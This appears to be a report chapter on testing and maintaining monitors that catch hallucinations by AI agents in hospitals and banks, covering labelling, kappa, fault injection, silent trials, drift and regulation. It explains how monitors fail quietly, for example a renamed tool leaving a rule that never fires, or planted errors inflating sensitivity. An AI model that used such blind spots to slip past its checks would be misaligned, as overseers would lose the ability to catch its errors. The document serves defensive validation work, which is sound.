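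A firm may want to guarantee both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of requests handled without review. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certify or Refuse* that no method can reliably certify both in a new field if the firm knows only a limit on how much the mix of requests has changed. More data helps only if the firm can also describe the change in more detail, for example as new proportions of request types it listed in advance.

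In simulations of 1,024 settings, Liu and colleagues' method certified both guarantees in 583 when it was given the exact change in the mix, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. It certified no false guarantees in either case. When they tried to move a question-answering system from Wikipedia articles to news stories, the method did not certify any threshold.

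## Testing a monitor and keeping it valid

A hospital that wants to rely on a monitor has to test it on its own agent's runs, and test it again when the agent changes. First, practitioners define the errors that matter. Experts then label a sample of real runs, and the hospital sets some of those runs aside for a final test. It reports the results by type and severity of error, then lets the monitor run silently on live work before allowing it to block anything.

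### Defining the errors and choosing the runs

A definition of hallucination has to be concrete enough for two people to apply it the same way. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three language models write letters asking US insurers to approve treatments. They checked for five kinds of hallucination: drugs the case didn't mention, made-up clinical trials, clinical values missing from the case, wrong diagnosis codes and false details of an insurer's policy. A bank would need a different list, with entries for the wrong company or period.

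Practitioners also have to decide how serious each error is. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* puts a tenfold overdose in the most harmful of four levels and a tenfold underdose one level lower. Failing to replace magnesium is also in the top level if the patient's magnesium is below 1.0 mg/dL. *AgenticFinBench* grades a factual error by its effect on the answer, so the same wrong figure can be trivial in one report and critical in another. It deducts 3 points out of 100 if the error doesn't weaken what the user asked for, 12 if it weakens an important fact or comparison, and 25 if it reverses the main conclusion.

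The runs should be a random sample of real work. Most of *AgenticFinBench*'s questions came from 14,697 requests that users made over 30 days, but the researchers removed duplicates and requests that depended on an earlier conversation. In the largest batch, they also took at most three questions per user. Those choices suit a benchmark that needs variety, but a bank that tested its monitor on such a set would learn nothing about false alarms on follow-up questions, which its staff may ask often.

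### How well labellers agree

Ideally, two experts label each run without seeing each other's labels or the monitor's score, and a third settles any disagreement. *AgenticFinBench* used three senior financial experts this way and also hid which model wrote each answer.

The share of runs on which two experts agree can be misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two clinicians label the same 200 runs:

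| | Clinician B: hallucinated | Clinician B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: hallucinated** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Clinician A: sound** | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| **Total** | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 184 runs, or 92%. But each calls 90% of the runs sound, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. The chance that both say "hallucinated" would be 0.1 × 0.1, and the chance that both say "sound" would be 0.9 × 0.9, which adds up to 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

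κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians agreed on only 12 of the 28 runs that at least one of them called hallucinated.

The experts in *AgenticFinBench* did better, though not equally well on every kind of question:

| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts | κ between experts | κ, automatic evaluator and final labels |
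|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trajectory supports a claim | 93% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Whether a claim is true | 90% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion | 86% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Whether an answer has a listed fault | 85% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Their 93% agreement on whether the trajectory supports a claim is almost the same as the clinicians' 92%, but κ is far higher because the sample was more evenly split between supported and unsupported claims. A hospital should therefore publish the table of counts along with κ.

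Agreement fell when the question needed more judgement. Two of the experts compared whole answers and agreed on which was better 71% of the time. The same may be true in medicine. Ghafouri cites a study in which physicians and model judges agreed less on clinical reasoning and safety than on criteria that concern only the text.

Some disagreements come from the definition, as when one doctor accepts "peptic ulcer" as a sound inference and another wants to see it in the transcript. Others happen because one expert knows something the other doesn't, or overlooks a line. A third expert can settle individual cases, but if the same dispute recurs, the hospital should rewrite the definition and have the experts use it to label new runs.

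Even perfect agreement between two experts doesn't make their labels right, because both may rely on the same faulty reference. Awan and Raza's invented patients had to be corrected before they could serve as an answer key. A clinical review changed 14 diagnosis codes, and a later audit found six more errors, including a miscalculated stroke-risk score.

### How wrong labels distort the results

Suppose a perfect monitor checks 1,000 runs and flags exactly the 50 that contain a hallucination. The experts who label the runs miss 5 of those 50 and wrongly label 19 of the other 950 (2%) as hallucinated.

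The experts' labels now mark 64 runs as hallucinated, and the monitor flagged 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 70%, even though it caught every real hallucination, because the other 19 runs were sound but mislabelled. Its measured precision is 90%, because the 5 hallucinations that the experts overlooked count as false alarms. The wrong labels on sound runs cause most of the error, which grows as hallucinations become rarer.

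Wrong labels can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. If the labels come from a language model similar to the one behind the monitor, both may miss the same errors. *AgenticFinBench* checked for a related bias, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored its own answers in four of the configurations. A model from another family rescored the answers to 100 questions, and the researchers found no clear sign that DeepSeek had favoured its own answers.

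A sound audit rechecks the cases where the monitor and the labels disagree, plus a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would repair the example above, but it can't find hallucinations that both the monitor and the experts missed. Awan and Raza's manual audit of their scoring program had a similar gap. The program had marked letters down for writing "right heart catheterization" instead of "RHC", and for informal language because "carvedilol" contains "lol". The audit made 62 corrections, all of which raised scores, but they did not systematically look for scores that were too high.

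### Holding back a test set

Developers adjust a monitor's prompt, rules and threshold until it does well on the runs they have. Its score on those runs then overstates its performance, so the hospital needs other labelled runs that nobody has used for tuning. The hospital should split the data by patient or task, because two runs on the same patient share a chart, and a monitor tuned on one may do well on the other for that reason alone. Testing on runs that took place after those used for tuning is better still, since the monitor will always be checking later runs in practice.

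Related runs also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Ghafouri's 416 planted errors came from at most 162 tasks, so she calculated the margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

The results should then give counts for each type of error at each level of severity. In Ghafouri's study, a majority of judges missed 18 of the errors in the two most harmful levels, and all 18 were misreported values. An average over all the errors would hide this. But it is easy to read too much into small groups. MedGemma missed 4 of the 12 errors in the top level (33%, 95% interval 8% to 67%). Nine of those 12 were wrong doses, so the top level mostly measures how well judges catch one kind of error.

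### What zero errors in 135 letters can prove

Awan and Raza found no clinical hallucinations in their 135 letters, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.2%. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the rate p for which (1 − p)^135 = 0.05, the same calculation that gave 59 hallucinations for a 5% miss rate. At a 2.2% hallucination rate, an insurer that received 10,000 such letters would see about 220 with a hallucination. To get the limit below 1%, the researchers would have needed 299 letters without a hallucination, and to get it below 0.1%, they would have needed 2,995.

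The 2.2% limit holds only if the checks would have found every hallucination. Awan and Raza describe a detailed manual review of only five letters, in which they compared each drug, dose, value and trial with the case. Finding no hallucinations in five letters would, on its own, be consistent with a rate of up to 45%. The 135 letters also cover only 45 cases, because GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one letter per case. With 45 letters per model, the limit for any one model is 6.4%.

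The task gave the models little chance to hallucinate because the prompt supplied the diagnosis and its code, the drug and dose, and the outcome of every earlier treatment. An agent that has to find those facts in an incomplete record has many more chances to go wrong, and Awan and Raza expect a higher rate in practice.

The study may have missed invented billing codes in the letters. Its description of the prompt doesn't mention billing codes for procedures, yet 45 letters included them. The models presumably drew these codes from their training data, and a wrong code wouldn't have fit any of the five categories. The study supports the narrower conclusion that models given a complete and orderly case seldom distort its clinical facts.

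### Planted errors and natural ones

When hallucinations are very rare, a random sample contains too few to measure a monitor's sensitivity. Testers can instead create as many faulty runs as they need by planting errors in correct ones, a method known as fault injection. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers plant bugs to see whether their tests catch them.

Judges may detect a planted error from traces of the edit rather than from the error itself. To check for this, Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as rearranging the fields of an order or writing 3.1 as 3.10. These edits barely changed the judges' verdicts, so the judges weren't reacting simply to the presence of an edit.

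Fault injection can't measure how often each error occurs naturally, because the tester decides how many to plant. Ghafouri also ran the rule checker on 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark had marked as correct. It flagged 9, and in all 9 the agent had rightly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified this. The checker couldn't detect wrong codes, so the ordinary runs may have contained other errors, but the mix of errors was clearly different from the planted one.

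The overall score depends on the mix of error types. A majority of judges caught 35% of the planted misreported values and about 95% of the other planted errors, or 87% overall. If half of a hospital's real errors were misreported values, the same judges would catch about 65% of all its errors.

The setting can be artificial too. Of the 34 correct runs in which Ghafouri's agents ordered medication, 32 were scripted rather than real, so the runs in which dose errors were planted were unusually tidy. An agent that really gets a dose wrong may defend it in its report or make a second mistake because of the first, but each planted run had just one error. Testers can also only plant errors they have thought of. Planted errors can therefore make a monitor look better than it is. Mohammadi's judge, for example, caught a much smaller share of natural early stops than of planted ones.

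Planted errors are therefore useful for comparing two monitors, finding blind spots, and testing whether a monitor catches dangerous errors before they occur in a hospital. Estimates of how many errors a monitor will miss have to come from real runs.

### A silent trial on live work

In a silent trial, the monitor scores live runs but nobody acts on its scores, and experts label a sample afterwards. The trial shows how many alarms the monitor would raise on an ordinary day. If a monitor wrongly flags 3% of correct orders, a hospital whose agent places 2,000 correct orders a day would get 60 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, those would take five hours of a pharmacist's time.

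The trial also catches faults in the monitor's connection to the hospital's software. Ghafouri asked her judges for the probability that a run was unsafe, but many gave high numbers with a verdict of "safe", apparently reporting their confidence in the verdict instead. A harness that treated those numbers as the probability that a run was unsafe would have blocked sound orders.

If the trial goes well, the hospital can show the alarms to staff and later let the monitor block the most dangerous actions. The hospital should keep collecting labels at each stage, because the alarms change what people do. Once a pharmacist sees which orders the monitor has flagged, the pharmacist's opinion of those orders is no longer an independent label.

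### Why a valid monitor goes stale

A validated monitor can stop working even if nobody changes it, and the simplest cause is a renamed tool. Suppose a rule forbids medicationrequest.create unless lab.search came first. If the hospital renames lab.search, the rule will flag every order, and staff will quickly notice. But if it renames medicationrequest.create, the rule will never apply again, and the lack of alarms will make it look as if the agent is following the rule.

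A new harness or prompt can change how much evidence is available to the monitor. In *AgenticFinBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 had no recorded tool calls in 5.7% of its responses on the Pi harness, 33.0% on DSH and 56.5% on Codex CLI. A monitor that compares answers with tool responses would have had no tool responses to use in more than half of those Codex CLI runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made a median of 20 calls per response on Pi and 75 on Codex CLI, so a monitor that checks every call would have nearly four times as many chances to raise a false alarm in a typical Codex CLI run as in a typical Pi run.

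Vendors can update the model behind a service without notice, and the new model may make different errors or describe them more convincingly. A change in the mix of cases degrades a monitor more gradually. If a hospital opens a kidney clinic, many more of its patients will have unusual potassium levels, and a monitor threshold set using earlier patients may no longer be suitable.

### Checks that detect the change

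The easiest check is to log which model, prompt, tool list and harness version produced each run, and to retest the monitor whenever one of them changes. For the retest, the hospital has to give the new agent a set of standard tasks and label what it does, because the old labelled runs came from the old agent. The hospital can also send a few planted errors through the live system every day, on test patients. In the renaming example, an order planted without a laboratory check would raise no alarm, which would show that the rule had stopped working.

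A sudden change in the number of alarms is another warning sign. If a monitor normally flags 30 of 1,000 runs a day, chance alone will rarely take the count below 14 or above 46. A steady count doesn't show that the monitor still works, because the agent may have begun to make errors the monitor can't detect.

Only an audit of runs that the monitor did not flag can reveal this. Suppose a bank's agent completes 10,000 runs in a quarter. Experts label every flagged run and a random sample of the others:

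| | Runs | Runs labelled | Hallucinations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| **Not flagged** | 9,600 | 600 | 3 | 48 |

Each unflagged run in the sample represents 16 unflagged runs, so the 3 hallucinations found in the sample imply an estimated 48 in total. The monitor's sensitivity is then 160/208, or about 77%. If the bank had labelled only the flagged runs, it would have known the monitor's precision (40%) but could not have estimated how many hallucinations the monitor missed.

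An estimate based on only three cases is imprecise. The 95% interval for the number of missed hallucinations runs from about 10 to 140, so the sensitivity could be anywhere between 53% and 94%. If the bank labelled 2,400 unflagged runs and found 12 hallucinations, the range for sensitivity would narrow to between 66% and 87%. A bank that can't label that many runs every quarter could sample more heavily from those where a miss would do the most harm, such as runs that move money, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

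### What human reviewers catch

Most plans for using a monitor have a person review its alarms. US bank supervisors distinguish two arrangements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop approves an action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in, which requires both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Someone watching an agent place forty orders a minute lacks that practical ability, even with the authority to intervene.

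People who see too many false alarms stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in hospital ordering systems. Overriding an alert is often right, because many don't matter for the patient in question. But a monitor whose alarms are correct 25% of the time would add to these alerts, and a doctor used to dismissing them may dismiss the correct ones too.

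Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people accept the software's output too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Reading an image differs from checking an agent's report, but people could also over-rely on a monitor when it passes a run. The doctor may take the missing alarm as a sign that somebody has already checked the dose. Similar over-reliance may explain the lighter editing of AI drafts at NYU Langone.

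People who forecast how much time AI will save tend to assume that reviews will be quick. Awan and Raza estimate that a doctor could review a drafted letter in 5 to 10 minutes instead of writing one in 20 to 30. They didn't time anybody, and a reviewer who compares every drug, dose and date with the chart may need longer.

A hospital can measure its reviewers just as it measures the monitor, by planting errors in a safe copy of their queue and counting how many they catch. It can also make errors easier to catch by showing the laboratory response next to the sentence that relies on it. If the monitor flags 80% of errors and the reviewers catch half of those, the two together stop only 40%.

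### What regulators require

US financial and medical regulators and the EU's AI Act all address monitoring, but none sets a maximum hallucination rate for agents or a minimum sensitivity for monitors.

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, published its annual oversight report on December 9, 2025. The report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its chapter *GenAI* suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors. For agents, it also suggests tracking their actions and decisions and limiting what they may do. These suggestions are not new rules, but existing duties, such as supervising the business properly, apply to AI as they do to any other tool.

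FINRA defines hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. This definition is broader than the one in *AgenticFinBench* because it includes errors that the agent copied from a source. A brokerage firm that monitored only for ungrounded claims would miss some of the errors that FINRA, its regulator, counts as hallucinations.

Guidance on agents is still developing. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes the kinds of agents that FINRA's member firms are exploring, including some that execute trades. Ruppert notes that this description creates no new requirements.

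On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models. The Federal Reserve published its version as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

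The guidance could apply to some of a bank's monitors and not others. It covers methods that use statistics to turn data into estimates, but not fixed rules. A small classifier that scores an agent's runs might therefore be covered, while a rule checker and a language-model judge would not be. This is an interpretation of the definitions, and the agencies have not stated it themselves.

On November 4, the OCC addressed agents in a framework for its bank examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover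 both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and that the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices plan how they will monitor a device after sale, because new kinds of patients or data can make it less accurate. Under separate guidance, manufacturers can get advance approval for specific changes to a device and for the tests each change must pass. Administrative software generally doesn't count as a medical device in the US, so a tool that writes insurance letters probably wouldn't fall under either.

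The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main monitoring duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness and many AI medical devices. The supplier of such a system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, and state its level of accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires this level to be "appropriate" but doesn't give a figure. The hospital or bank that uses the system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. The people who oversee the system must also know about the tendency to over-rely on it.

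These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.
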